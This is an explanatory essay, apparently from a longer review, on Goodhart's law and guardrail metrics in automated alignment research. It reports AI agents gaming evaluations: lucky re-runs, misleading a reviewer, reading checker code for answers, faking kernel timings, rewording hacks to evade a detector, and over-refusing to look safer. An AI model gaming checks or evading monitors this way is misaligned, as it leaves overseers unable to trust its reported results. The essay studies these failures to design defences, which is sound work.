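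Most of the cheating that Chen and colleagues detected was an attempt to exploit this noise. An AI monitor scanned the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and another model reviewed the suspicious ones. They flagged 39 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent only re-ran the same model, hoping for a higher score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer that approved proposals (some methods fell into more than one category). Only one of the 39, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods the study reported.

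A guardrail metric can't distinguish a lucky re-run from the original, because the model is the same. Averaging all of a model's scores would remove the incentive to re-run it. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, treats such re-runs as a weakness in how the evaluator controls variance. Akhbari also notes that the bias depends on the total number of candidates evaluated, so spreading the same search over more rounds doesn't necessarily reduce it.

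*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* suggests that this variant may not belong under Goodhart's law, because it may be just the unavoidable error of using an imperfect measure. If the noise is normal and has the same variance for every method, the method with the highest score is indeed still the best choice, and only its score is wrong.

Choosing the highest-scoring option can itself go wrong when very large errors are relatively common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, then among the top scores a higher score goes with a lower true value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the term "benign Goodhart" for cases in which the goal has the heavier tail and optimization remains useful. A fresh test exposes a huge error that happened by chance, but not one that recurs, such as an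 AI judge giving full marks to any answer that contains a certain phrase.

### Extremal: outside the tested range

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways a metric can fail at extremes. The designer may have used a simplified formula that is accurate only in the range they observed, or the relationship between the metric and the goal may change beyond some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure.

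Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety edit of strength x improves a model by

x − x²/20,

and that a designer who has tested only strengths up to 2 uses x as the score. In that range the score is at most 0.2 too high. The true optimum is at x = 10, where the model is 5 points better than at the start, but the score keeps rising after that. At x = 20 the improvement is gone, and at x = 30 the model is 15 points worse than at the start. A gate that rejects any x above 2 prevents this. It also limits the improvement to 1.8 points, until the designer tests stronger edits and moves the gate.

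Chen and colleagues used a gate of this kind when an AI judge rated models for harmful behaviour in conversation. The judge would have found nothing harmful in a model that produced only babble, so they counted a response as degenerate if it had fewer than three words or if fewer than 40% of its words were distinct. They rejected any model that produced significantly more conversations made up entirely of degenerate responses than the original model did. The gate excludes some models for which the judge's ratings would be meaningless, but it doesn't measure harm itself. A model that gave fluent but irrelevant answers to every question would still pass.

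Marking the whole range is harder, because a model can change in many ways. A KL penalty is a general attempt to do so, but it depends on the score being reliable near the original model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example in which it isn't. A model chooses among five possible answers. It gives one of them half the time, and that answer is worthless, but the evaluator rates it at 0.9 out of 1. A limited form of optimization makes this answer more common, which raises the average score from 0.75 to 0.87 while true quality falls from 0.31 to 0.04. The divergence from the original model is only about 0.44 nats, below the 0.64-nat limit for picking the best of four answers. A guardrail that marks a range is therefore useful only if somebody has validated the score inside that range, including on the model's most common answers.

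### Causal: a symptom without its cause

A metric can track a goal because both have the same cause. If an optimizer raises the metric directly, the goal may not improve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Selecting the answers it rates highly then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

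Wahi describes a working system that used an AI judge to check whether explanations matched the expected reasoning. Adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary in the system's prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. Sound reasoning would presumably have led to more accurate findings as well as suitable vocabulary.

A second metric helps here only if it measures what the shortcut leaves out. Checking whether explanations were well organized would have added another symptom a prompt could imitate. Precision was a better choice because it depended on finding real defects. But precision hadn't worsened, so an ordinary gate would have accepted the new prompt. To reject it, the designer would have had to require an *improvement* in precision or make it part of the objective.

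An experiment by Chen and colleagues illustrates the same weakness. They gave a team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, which the agents had not optimized, it lost ground on one (−11.9%) and closed 2.0% of the headroom on the other. A gate that required no loss could have rejected the method for the −11.9% result but not for the 2.0% result. In the main runs, the agents' score was the geometric mean of their results on three to five benchmarks, so they had to improve on all of them at once.

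Conventional guardrail metrics work well against shortcuts that do damage, such as refusing every request. If a shortcut only leaves the work undone, the objective itself should include the missing quality.

### Adversarial: the metric changes the behaviour

Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a bounty on cobras in colonial India. People supposedly bred cobras to collect the reward, leaving the country with more snakes than before. In such cases the agent responds to the measurement itself, so it will respond to a new guardrail too.

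In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect this variant in their experiments on reward models, because the models they used were not capable of adversarial strategies. They warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models were capable of them. By August 2026, an agent in Chen and colleagues' study had planned how to describe its training data so that constraints modelled on a benchmark would look generic. None of the attempts to copy a format or mislead the reviewer reached the top three. This result is evidence that the study's protections worked, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

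The detector in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) shows how a good measurement could become worse when used as a guardrail. It examines records of AI agents working on command-line tasks, and it catches 83% of the hacks while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest runs. The researchers had an AI model rewrite the agents' explanations in 30 of the caught hacks, using neutral technical language and leaving every command unchanged. Seven then escaped detection. If a designer used this detector as a gate, a search could favour agents that describe their hacks blandly. A gate that checks whether a model says it is being tested has a similar weakness, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

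*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends leaving the final decision to fixed, mechanical checks that an optimizer can't persuade. In its experiments, six rounds of repairs to an AI judge achieved little. Four rounds of changes to the content of the judge's instructions had no effect, and the only gain came from constraining the order of its output.

Mechanical checks also have weaknesses. In the records that Belenky and colleagues studied, some agents, which researchers had encouraged to cheat, read the source code of the program that checked their work and extracted the expected answers. So a designer also needs to keep the agent from accessing the check. Wahi adds that a mechanical check covers only what it tests, since a correctly formatted answer can still be wrong. A panel of AI judges doesn't solve the problem either, because the judges may share a preference for long answers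 or familiar phrases.

Separate user accounts, hidden test data and a monitor that reads the agents' code limit what an agent can do or learn. They are not guardrail metrics, because they don't score the model the agent produces. These protections matter more as agents improve. Wang and Huang conjecture that capable agents will make their work harder to evaluate. They distinguish a "Goodhart regime", in which the evaluation stays fixed and more metrics help, from a "Campbell regime", in which the agent may degrade the evaluation faster than the designer can extend it.

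### Sorting real cases

Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the variants often occur together. Re-running a test to get a lucky score is regressional because it exploits noise, and also adversarial because the agent does it on purpose. Refusing everything could be extremal, because a 100% refusal rate is far outside the range in which refusals indicate good judgment. It could also be causal, because the model refuses without judging anything. The label hardly matters in these two cases, because retesting deals with the re-run and harmless requests expose the refusals either way.

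Papers can define the same Goodhart variant differently, which can lead a designer to the wrong repair. Belenky and colleagues argue that the taxonomy is useful because each variant calls for a different remedy, but they define the regressional variant as a correlation that holds in training and weakens under optimization. That is closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant mean by extremal. A designer who took the label from one paper and the remedy from the other might retest the winner, get the same high score and wrongly conclude that there was no problem.

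Belenky and colleagues also classify 2,243 "hollow implementations", which pass a check without doing the task properly, as extremal. They could equally be causal, since the agent gets a passing result without writing working code. A designer who treats them as extremal might look for limits on how far the score can be trusted, while one who treats them as causal would run the code on new inputs, which is more likely to expose the problem.

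Other papers from 2026 use the taxonomy loosely or replace it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the four variants to compare problems with benchmarks and problems with reward models, without claiming that these problems share a cause. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) cites Manheim and Garrabrant but treats Goodhart's law as a single phenomenon, which it extends to loopholes in real regulations. The differences between variants may not matter much for that purpose, but they matter when choosing a guardrail.

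*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) instead sorts exploits by where they act. Some take advantage of surface features such as length or politeness, others use blind spots in the evaluator, and others alter the environment, for example by rewriting tests. This helps a designer decide where to add protection. If an agent can rewrite its tests, revoking its permission to edit them is more useful than adding another score. Akhbari similarly attributes exploits to the evaluator's integrity or its variance, which correspond roughly to adversarial and regressional failures.

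Wahi's scheme classifies optimization by what changes during it. In the first case, the search only selects among a fixed model's outputs. In the second, it adapts the model to a fixed evaluator. In the third, the model and the evaluator both change in response to each other. Adding a guardrail after every exploit is an example of the third case, so testing the new guardrail against old exploits can't show how well it will work once the search adapts to it. The scheme usefully adds to the four variants because the same shortcut may be harmless in a single selection but persist in a search that builds on its earlier results.

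The original four variants of Goodhart's law are the most direct guide to whether another metric is worth adding, but no classification scheme replaces examining the particular shortcut.

| Variant | Does another guardrail metric help? | What else the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Not as a gate, though averaging in another measurement of the same quality reduces the noise | A fresh test of the winner, and an average over repeated runs of the same model |
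| Extremal | Yes, if it marks the range in which somebody validated the score | Checks of the score inside that range, and new tests before extending it |
| Causal | Yes, if it measures the cause that the shortcut bypasses | A requirement that this quality improve, where the shortcut merely leaves it unchanged |
| Adversarial | Perhaps only until the optimizer adapts to it | Tests the agent can't read or alter, monitoring of its actions, and continued revision |

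## What a few gates caught and missed in automated safety research

A short list of guardrail metrics can work only if a strong search finds just a few kinds of degenerate solution. The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues offers evidence on this. They let AI agents optimize safety scores for days and recorded which gates rejected the results. Their tests of general ability also show how much damage a gate can let through.

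### How the agents searched

For each of ten alignment failures, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 then read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from the agent or a larger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent it to a separate evaluator, which returned only scores. The agent posted its results and code on a forum that the other four could read, then started again in a new session with notes on what it had tried.

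The targets were small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the researchers chose a model with room to improve, which meant its starting score on every safety benchmark had to be between 0.05 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Target model | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
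| Deception | States something it knows to be false when pressured | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
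| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

The last column gives the share of headroom that the best accepted method closed, as a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks for that failure. A method that closed 90% of the headroom on two benchmarks and 1% on a third would get only 20%, and one that left any benchmark at or below its starting score would get zero. The best methods also beat the original models on a benchmark that no agent had optimized.

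This score already partly guards against degenerate solutions. One hallucination benchmark, for instance, also checks whether a response is useful, so a model can't score well by saying nothing. The researchers told the agents that refusing, hedging or always rejecting a claim would not raise the score.

The capability gate rejected a method if the confidence interval for its score was entirely below the original model's on any of three public tests. The tests used 300 multiple-choice MMLU questions from 57 subjects, 200 GSM8K school mathematics problems, and 200 IFEval prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as a required format. The gate also disqualified some of the 30 ideas that human safety researchers had submitted for comparison, so automated searches aren't the only source of methods that damage general ability.

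### Ten failures at once

A search that targets one failure could make another worse without affecting the search's score. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two further searches that scored ten safety dimensions together, on the larger models GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which have 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents worked on each model for seven days, with eight GPUs per agent.

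Running several benchmarks for every dimension would have been slow, so the researchers used an *open-ended audit*, in which a human or AI auditor invents new scenarios instead of using a fixed test set. Each submitted model went through 548 adversarial conversations, and an AI judge rated it from 1 to 10 on every dimension, with higher ratings for worse behaviour. The dimensions included deception, self-harm, child safety and harmful uplift (real help in causing harm).

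With ten dimensions, a plain geometric mean would be too harsh, because a method that improved nine and left one unchanged would score zero. The researchers replaced it with a coverage-weighted score:

score = (k/10) × (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ)^(1/k).

Here k is the number of dimensions that improved, and c₁ to cₖ are the percentages of headroom closed on those dimensions. Closing 20% on all ten gives a score of 20, and so does closing 40% on five. Closing 50% on one gives 5.

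The formula leaves out every dimension that failed to improve, whether it stayed the same or got much worse. As a result, a method can score higher by making a dimension worse. For example, a method that closes 40% of the headroom on nine dimensions and 1% on the tenth scores about 28. If it instead leaves the tenth slightly worse than it was originally, the score rises to 36.

Something close to this happened on the 32B model. The best accepted method closed 9.4% of the headroom on harmful uplift. If it had closed none, its score would have fallen only from 21.6 to 21.4, so the agents had almost no incentive to make that much progress. This may be one reason harmful uplift got worse more often than any other dimension, in 135 of 340 submissions on the 32B model and 51 of 227 on the 72B model.

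The researchers expected shortcuts of this kind and added four gates to the existing tests of general ability.

| Gate | Shortcut it blocks | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Producing babble, in which a judge finds nothing harmful | Conversations made up entirely of very short or repetitive replies |
| Evaluation awareness | Behaving well only during a recognized test | How openly the model mentions that it is being tested |
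| No regression | Making one dimension worse to improve others | Each of the ten safety ratings |
| Over-refusal | Refusing more requests of every kind | Needless refusals, from 1 for none to 10 for refusing a plainly harmless request |

Each gate compares the trained model with the original on the same audit and allows for measurement noise. Over-refusal caused nearly all the rejections.

| Result | 32B model | 72B model |
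|---|---|---|
| Submissions scored | 340 | 227 |
| Rejected by at least one gate | 73 | 90 |
| Rejected for over-refusal, alone or with other faults | 69 | 84 |
| Rejected for making a safety dimension worse | 2 | 0 |
| Best score that passed every gate | 21.61 | 38.66 |
| Highest rejected score | 48.02 | 54.42 |

On the 32B model, the highest-scoring rejected submission beat the best accepted one on nine of the ten dimensions and did worse only on child safety. It closed 64.5% of the headroom on sycophancy, compared with 16.7%, and 43.2% on harmful uplift, compared with 9.4%. But its average over-refusal rating was 1.87, up from 1.01 for the original model. That average would mean needless refusals in about 22% of conversations if the judge rated each one a 5, or about 10% if it rated each one a 10.

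This model was far from refusing everything, and some of its safety gains may have been real. The gate can't separate those gains from the ones that came from refusing, so it discards the whole submission. Chen and colleagues point out that a method might reach similar scores without extra refusals, though their agents hadn't found one after a week.

The accepted winners also used up nearly all the over-refusal that the gates allowed. On the 32B model, the winner's average over-refusal rating was 1.047, and the lower end of its confidence interval was exactly at the limit of 1.024. If each needless refusal was rated 5, that average would mean about six needless refusals in 548 conversations, up from one or two for the original model. The 72B winner passed by a tiny margin too. Both results fit the earlier prediction that a hard search pushes helpfulness down towards the threshold, although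 these thresholds were strict enough to keep the loss small.

Improving one safety dimension rarely caused a significant loss on another. On the 72B model, 141 of 227 submissions improved all ten dimensions. On the 32B model, only 116 of 340 did, but they included nine of the ten best accepted submissions. The other 224 failed to improve at least one dimension, but the change was usually too small for the no-regression gate to distinguish from noise.

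### How far the rejection counts support a short list

Across the two searches, over-refusal was a factor in 153 of 163 rejections. The researchers had chosen the over-refusal gate before the searches began, because refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safer. This strongly supports the view that designers can foresee the main shortcuts. Without this gate but with all the others, the 72B search would have selected a submission that scored 42.81 and refused harmless requests more often than the original model.

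The school mathematics test caught a different problem and contributed to 24 of the 90 rejections on the 72B model, including the four with the highest scores. All four also refused too often, so a designer who checked only general ability would still have rejected them. Because gates overlap in this way, a short list is more reliable than the number of gates suggests.

But rejections count only the faults that the gates measure. The gates would not have rejected a submission for becoming worse at Swahili or programming. The 153 rejections therefore show that over-refusal was the most common fault among those the researchers tested for, but not how many other faults there were.

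The counts also depend on how sensitive each gate is. On the 32B model, the over-refusal gate could reject a model that needlessly refused in roughly one extra conversation per hundred, again assuming each such refusal was rated 5. The gates on general ability typically rejected a model only if its score fell by more than ten percentage points. If the researchers had measured mathematics and instruction following as precisely as refusals, those gates might have rejected many more submissions.

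A gate may also have few rejections because it deters agents from trying shortcuts that won't raise their score. The small number of rejections for incoherence or lost safety therefore doesn't mean that designers could safely remove those gates.

The rejected submissions weren't independent discoveries either, because the agents could read and extend one another's code. Dozens of rejections could come from variants of one method. The agents converged strongly in the main runs, where 98% of their methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In a separate jailbreak experiment, the researchers gave five agents five different human ideas to start from, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

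This convergence supports short lists as long as agents keep searching in the same way. To see what a less conventional search would find, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another AI model considered surprising. For sycophancy, the best score over a comparable number of attempts rose from 23% to 34% of the headroom, but the new winner did worse than the old one in an open-ended audit. For power seeking, the score stayed the same and the audit result improved greatly. Two cases are too few to show that unusual methods have more hidden faults, but guardrails chosen for familiar methods may not work as well on unfamiliar ones.

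The over-refusal gate could also miss needless caution on ordinary requests, because its ratings came from the same adversarial conversations as the safety scores. A model that became too cautious about cooking or tax questions might never show it in conversations designed to provoke harmful behaviour.

### Optimizing against one benchmark

Gates work alongside an objective, and some of the study's experiments used a much weaker objective. In the prompt-injection run already mentioned, for example, the agents optimized a single benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. The researchers tested the winning method on three other benchmarks, including InjecAgent.

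| Benchmark | Did the agents optimize it? | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | Yes | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | No | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | No | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | No | 69.4% |

In the text, Chen and colleagues discuss only the two Tensor Trust results and conclude that the method had learned something specific to one benchmark. That conclusion is too strong. Their chart shows that the method did almost as well on InjecAgent as on the benchmark it was built for, even though InjecAgent has a quite different format and tests agents that use tools.

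The method may have fixed only one form of prompt injection. Open Prompt Injection and InjecAgent both hide instructions in material that the model is processing, while the Tensor Trust attacks come from an online game. Even so, the method wouldn't adequately solve prompt injection as a whole, and in the main run the −11.9% would have reduced its score to zero.

The researchers repeated the experiment for jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each optimizing a different benchmark. This time they kept gates on general ability and over-refusal. The agents proposed 1,188 methods and the evaluator scored 453, of which 405 passed the gates.

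| Benchmark optimized | Headroom closed by the median agent's best method | Methods that passed the over-refusal gate | Methods that failed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% | 28.6% | 80.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% | 43.1% | 95.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% | not given | not given |

On HarmBench and StrongREJECT, the methods that failed the over-refusal gate closed more than twice as much headroom as those that passed. The gate required models to answer 58% of harmless requests, but one rejected model answered only 6%. A real search had produced a model close to the imaginary one that refuses everything.

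Each team's winning method passed the gates and did well on the benchmark it was optimized for, but its average score on three other refusal benchmarks was within 0.03 of the original model's. Each winner improved on one of the three and got worse on the other two. The gates excluded models that refused too much, but they did not ensure that the remaining methods worked against unfamiliar jailbreaks.

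Chen and colleagues recommend giving agents as many benchmarks as possible because they couldn't predict which single benchmark would lead to a general improvement. This partly supports people who doubt that a short list of guardrails is enough. The list may be short, but the objective has to cover many forms of the failure.

Even a broad objective can fail to capture what a task is meant to achieve. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated research projects at Arcadia Impact, in which the metrics that agents optimized often didn't match the intent of the task. The models sometimes cheated brazenly, and the researchers found it hard to predict when. Each run also produced a couple of hundred code changes full of jargon, and people who read them often got the wrong impression. Chen and colleagues studied failures that already had established benchmarks, so their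 gates faced an easier problem than guardrails for less well-defined research would.

### The loss of instruction following

The clearest damage that passed a gate in the main runs was a loss of instruction following. With the best method, the model followed every instruction on a smaller share of IFEval prompts in all ten runs. The share fell by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them (prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination). Mathematics scores also fell, by 10 points in the reward-hacking run and 5 in the social-bias run. MMLU scores stayed level or rose in eight of the ten runs.

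Anthropic wrote in its summary of the study that Claude had found fixes "without degrading capabilities". *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* uses the more cautious phrase "largely preserving", which the evidence supports, because capabilities fell in all ten runs. Any one fall could be noise, but if rises and falls were equally likely and the runs were independent, all ten would fall only once in 1,024 times. The runs weren't fully independent, because they used the same 200 prompts and some shared a target model. If we count only the five different models, the chance is 1 in 32. The size of the falls, which this calculation ignores, makes chance an even less likely explanation.

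The winning method for deception suggests how the damage could arise. It taught the model to stick to its own belief when a prompt added pressure or a false claim. The agent that proposed it noted that a naive version would teach the model to ignore any text added to a question, including a harmless request for a particular format, so it added training examples that rewarded following such requests. Instruction following still fell by about ten points in that run.

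The gate accepted these losses because 200 prompts give an imprecise measurement. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval extends about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

on either side of p. Suppose the original model gets 70% of 200 questions right, so its interval runs from about 63.6% to 76.4%. If the trained model gets 60%, its interval runs from about 53.2% to 66.8%. The two intervals overlap, so a model that has lost ten points passes. It would fail only if its score dropped below about 57%.

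| Original model's score | Fall needed to fail, 200 questions | Fall needed to fail, 800 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 11.0 points | 5.3 points |
| 70% | 13.2 points | 6.5 points |
| 50% | 13.6 points | 6.9 points |

Detecting a fall half as large takes four times as many questions, because the width of the interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. This kind of gate would need about 32,000 questions to reject a model for a one-point fall from 70%. The figures in the table are also optimistic, because they refer to the measured fall. A model whose true ability had dropped by exactly that amount would still pass about half the time.

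Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their gate rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. They kept the tests small so that all three could run in minutes for every submission. Small tests are reasonable for screening hundreds of methods, but a designer could run a much larger test on the few finalists.

Testing the difference between the scores directly would also have caught smaller drops without any new questions, because two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. If the models had answered separate sets of 200 questions, a direct test at the usual 5% level would reject a fall from 70% once it reached about 9 points, instead of the 13 needed for the intervals to stop overlapping.

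The models in fact answered the same questions, which allows a still more sensitive comparison. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, a method from 1947 that uses only the questions on which one model succeeds and the other fails. Suppose the original model gets 140 of 200 questions right and the trained model gets 120. If 30 answers changed from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the test statistic is

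(30 − 10)/√(30 + 10) = 3.2.

A value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, so this test would clearly reject a model that the study's gate accepts. By the same formula, a fall of 9.5 points on 200 prompts is significant unless the two models' results differ on nearly half of them. Such a gate would therefore very probably have caught the five largest falls in instruction following.

More questions still help. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark paper on a different task, gives an approximate formula for the smallest difference that a paired test will detect 80% of the time, with a 1% rate of false alarms:

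3.42 × √(d/n),

where d is the share of questions on which the models disagree. With 200 questions and 12% disagreement, it gives 8.4 points. With 800 questions it gives 4.2.

A stricter gate would probably have disqualified several of the study's winners and left the designers with lower-scoring methods. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much instruction following they are willing to give up for safety. In the current gate, the tolerated loss depends on the number of questions rather than on anyone's judgment of what is acceptable.

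Designers could instead choose the tolerance themselves and use a non-inferiority test. Suppose they would accept a loss of up to 5 points from a model that scores 70%. Testing the two models on separate questions would take about 1,300 questions per model to give a harmless method an 80% chance of passing. Testing both on the same questions would take only about 310 if the models disagreed on 10% of them. Schultzberg and colleagues recommend also testing for evidence of harm, in case the tolerance is too high. With a tolerance of 10 points, a precisely measured loss of 8 would pass the non-inferiority test but fail the test for harm.

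None of these tests can detect the loss of an ability that their questions don't cover. The researchers' version of IFEval left out five of the original 25 types of instruction, including instructions to answer in a particular language, because checking them would have required additional software. A model could therefore stop following requests to reply in Swahili, and adding more questions of the other 20 types wouldn't reveal it.

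## Whether patching after each exploit comes to an end

A designer who notices that a safety method has stopped a model from replying in Swahili can simply add a test of replies in Swahili. Many guardrails start as patches like this. People who think no list of guardrails can be complete expect the patching to go on forever, because after each patch the search moves to the nearest remaining exploit. Others trust short lists and expect the exploits to run out, or at least the ones worth using. In 2026 several research groups tested this by patching a scoring system, attacking it again and counting the exploits that still worked.

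### What a patch has to fix

Some exploits attack the scorer and produce a false score. An agent might read the answers from a file that the designer forgot to hide, or alter the program that times its work, and get credit for something it hasn't done. Other solutions obey every rule and earn accurate scores, but do poorly on something the metrics don't measure. For example, a model might refuse more jailbreaks but get worse at Swahili.

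Flaws in the scorer and unmeasured qualities need different patches. A designer can fix a flaw in the scorer by hiding the answers or moving the scoring to a separate machine, without reconsidering what makes a solution good. When a quality is unmeasured, the designer has to decide that it matters and then find a way to measure it. Most experiments on patching concern flaws in scorers, so they provide limited evidence about guardrail metrics.

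The answer also depends on what "coming to an end" means. In the strictest sense, it means that no exploit remains. For most purposes, it would be enough if the remaining exploits gained less than honest work. Suppose honest work gains 20 points, the best exploit gains 60, and each patch leaves a best remaining exploit worth 70% of the one before. After four patches, the best exploit gains about 14 points, so a search for the highest score will choose the honest method, even though the exploits never run out. We therefore can't judge whether patching has come to an end by counting new exploits unless we also know how much they gain.

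### Patching by hand

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes patching an environment by hand while AI agents searched it for high scores. The task was *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a strong model learns from training examples labeled imperfectly by a weaker one. It is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method closed, from 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher to 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

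Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on two datasets they hadn't used to develop it, one of mathematics answers and one of computer programs, so cheating doesn't fully explain the result. The result still may not apply widely, because a second method worked on the mathematics but failed on the programs, and another of the top methods gave no clear gain when the researchers tried it on a much larger production model.

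The agents also found several exploits, none of which the authors had foreseen. Some took advantage of the scorer. Agents retrained the same method with different random seeds and kept the model that happened to score best, or inferred hidden labels from changes in the score. Other exploits relied on patterns in the data. For example, the most common answer to a mathematics problem is often the right one, so an agent could label answers well while ignoring the weak teacher, which defeats the purpose of the task even though it involves no tampering.

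Wen and colleagues removed the labels from the agents' workspace and balanced the correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, but the agents still found exploits. When the researchers patched those exploits, the agents found new ones.

Limiting the number of submissions didn't help much either, because it suppressed the exploits only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of search. At any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully. One reason the limits did little against lucky seeds is that the error in the best score shrinks slowly as the number of tries falls. Cutting submissions from 1,000 to 100 removes less than a quarter of that error.

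Each dataset also had an *out-of-distribution* test, with questions that were harder or came from a different source. Shortcuts on the mathematics and programming datasets passed these tests too, presumably because the new questions had the same patterns. A held-out benchmark exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Wen and colleagues therefore used the chat dataset, which was harder to exploit, for the main search, and they recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets. They give no figures on how many patches they made or whether later exploits gained less. Patching didn't keep up in this one project, but that doesn't show that it never could.

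GPU kernels, small programs that do heavy arithmetic on graphics processors, provide a longer record of exploits and patches. The benchmark KernelBench asks models to write kernels that are both correct and fast. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common ways models scored well without writing such kernels. Some called an existing library instead of writing a kernel, or wrote one and never used it. Others did no computation and relied on a correct result left in memory, or did their work where the timer didn't count it. The lab warns that new exploits emerge after each patch, "often even harder to detect", and strongly recommends inspecting any high-scoring kernel by hand.

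The lab also proposes a check that doesn't require knowing the exploit. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion operations. In the number format concerned, an Nvidia H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second, so no legitimate kernel can finish in less than about 0.14 milliseconds. A faster time means that something is wrong. The check can't catch a false time above that limit, though. If the best legitimate kernel took 0.3 milliseconds, an exploit could produce a reported time of 0.15 milliseconds, which would look twice as fast, and go undetected. The check therefore limits the false speedup an exploit can produce but can't rule exploits out.

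*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) recommends the same physical limit because ways of gaming a kernel benchmark are "open-ended and hard to enumerate in advance". The exploits in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, were less varied than that description suggests. Its checks rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total.

| Type of exploit | Kernels rejected |
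|---|---|
| Computing with lower precision than the task asked for | 259 |
| Altering the timing functions | 134 |
| Hiding work from the timer | 100 |
| Reusing stored results | 67 |

If each kernel counts once, these four types account for 95% of the rejections. The figure covers only exploits that the checks could recognize, so rarer types may be missing. The most common exploit, computing with lower precision, is also the least like cheating, because the kernel does the calculation and its errors stay within the test's tolerance. To patch it, the designer has to decide how much precision matters, which is a question about quality rather than tampering.

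A growing list of checks can be effective even if it is never finished. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe a defence for live kernel-writing competitions with public evaluation code. It combines fixed rules from experts, a physical speed limit and an AI judge that looks for cheating. The design assumes that the list will keep growing, and when the judge is highly confident that it has found a new kind of hack, the finding becomes another fixed rule. After the researchers introduced the system, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998), although this comparison can't show whether cheating became rarer or just harder to recognize.

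### Turning every exploit into a new rule

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* automates the cycle of exploit and patch for a much more open-ended target, the rules that govern institutions. Its benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. The researchers built 32 of them from real regulations by removing the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They built another 20 around common types of loophole, and made the last 20 by retelling those in fictional worlds.

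At each iteration, a language model reads the rules, how outcomes are scored and the patches so far, then writes six strategies in ordinary language. A second model, acting as a simulator, matches each strategy to actions on a hidden list, works out the consequences and awards points. A strategy that breaks a patch earns nothing. The others earn more reward the higher they rank among the six, plus a bonus for beating the best score so far, and the first model trains on these rewards. Each successful exploit then becomes a new written rule, which joins the patches for the next iteration.

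The trained model was not told to look for loopholes, but within ten iterations it had rediscovered 61% of those that real authorities later closed. Without training, a model given its own growing list of patches found only 43%, fewer than the 54% it found when the researchers sampled all 60 strategies at once without patches. Training against the patches, rather than the patches alone, therefore drove the model to new loopholes.

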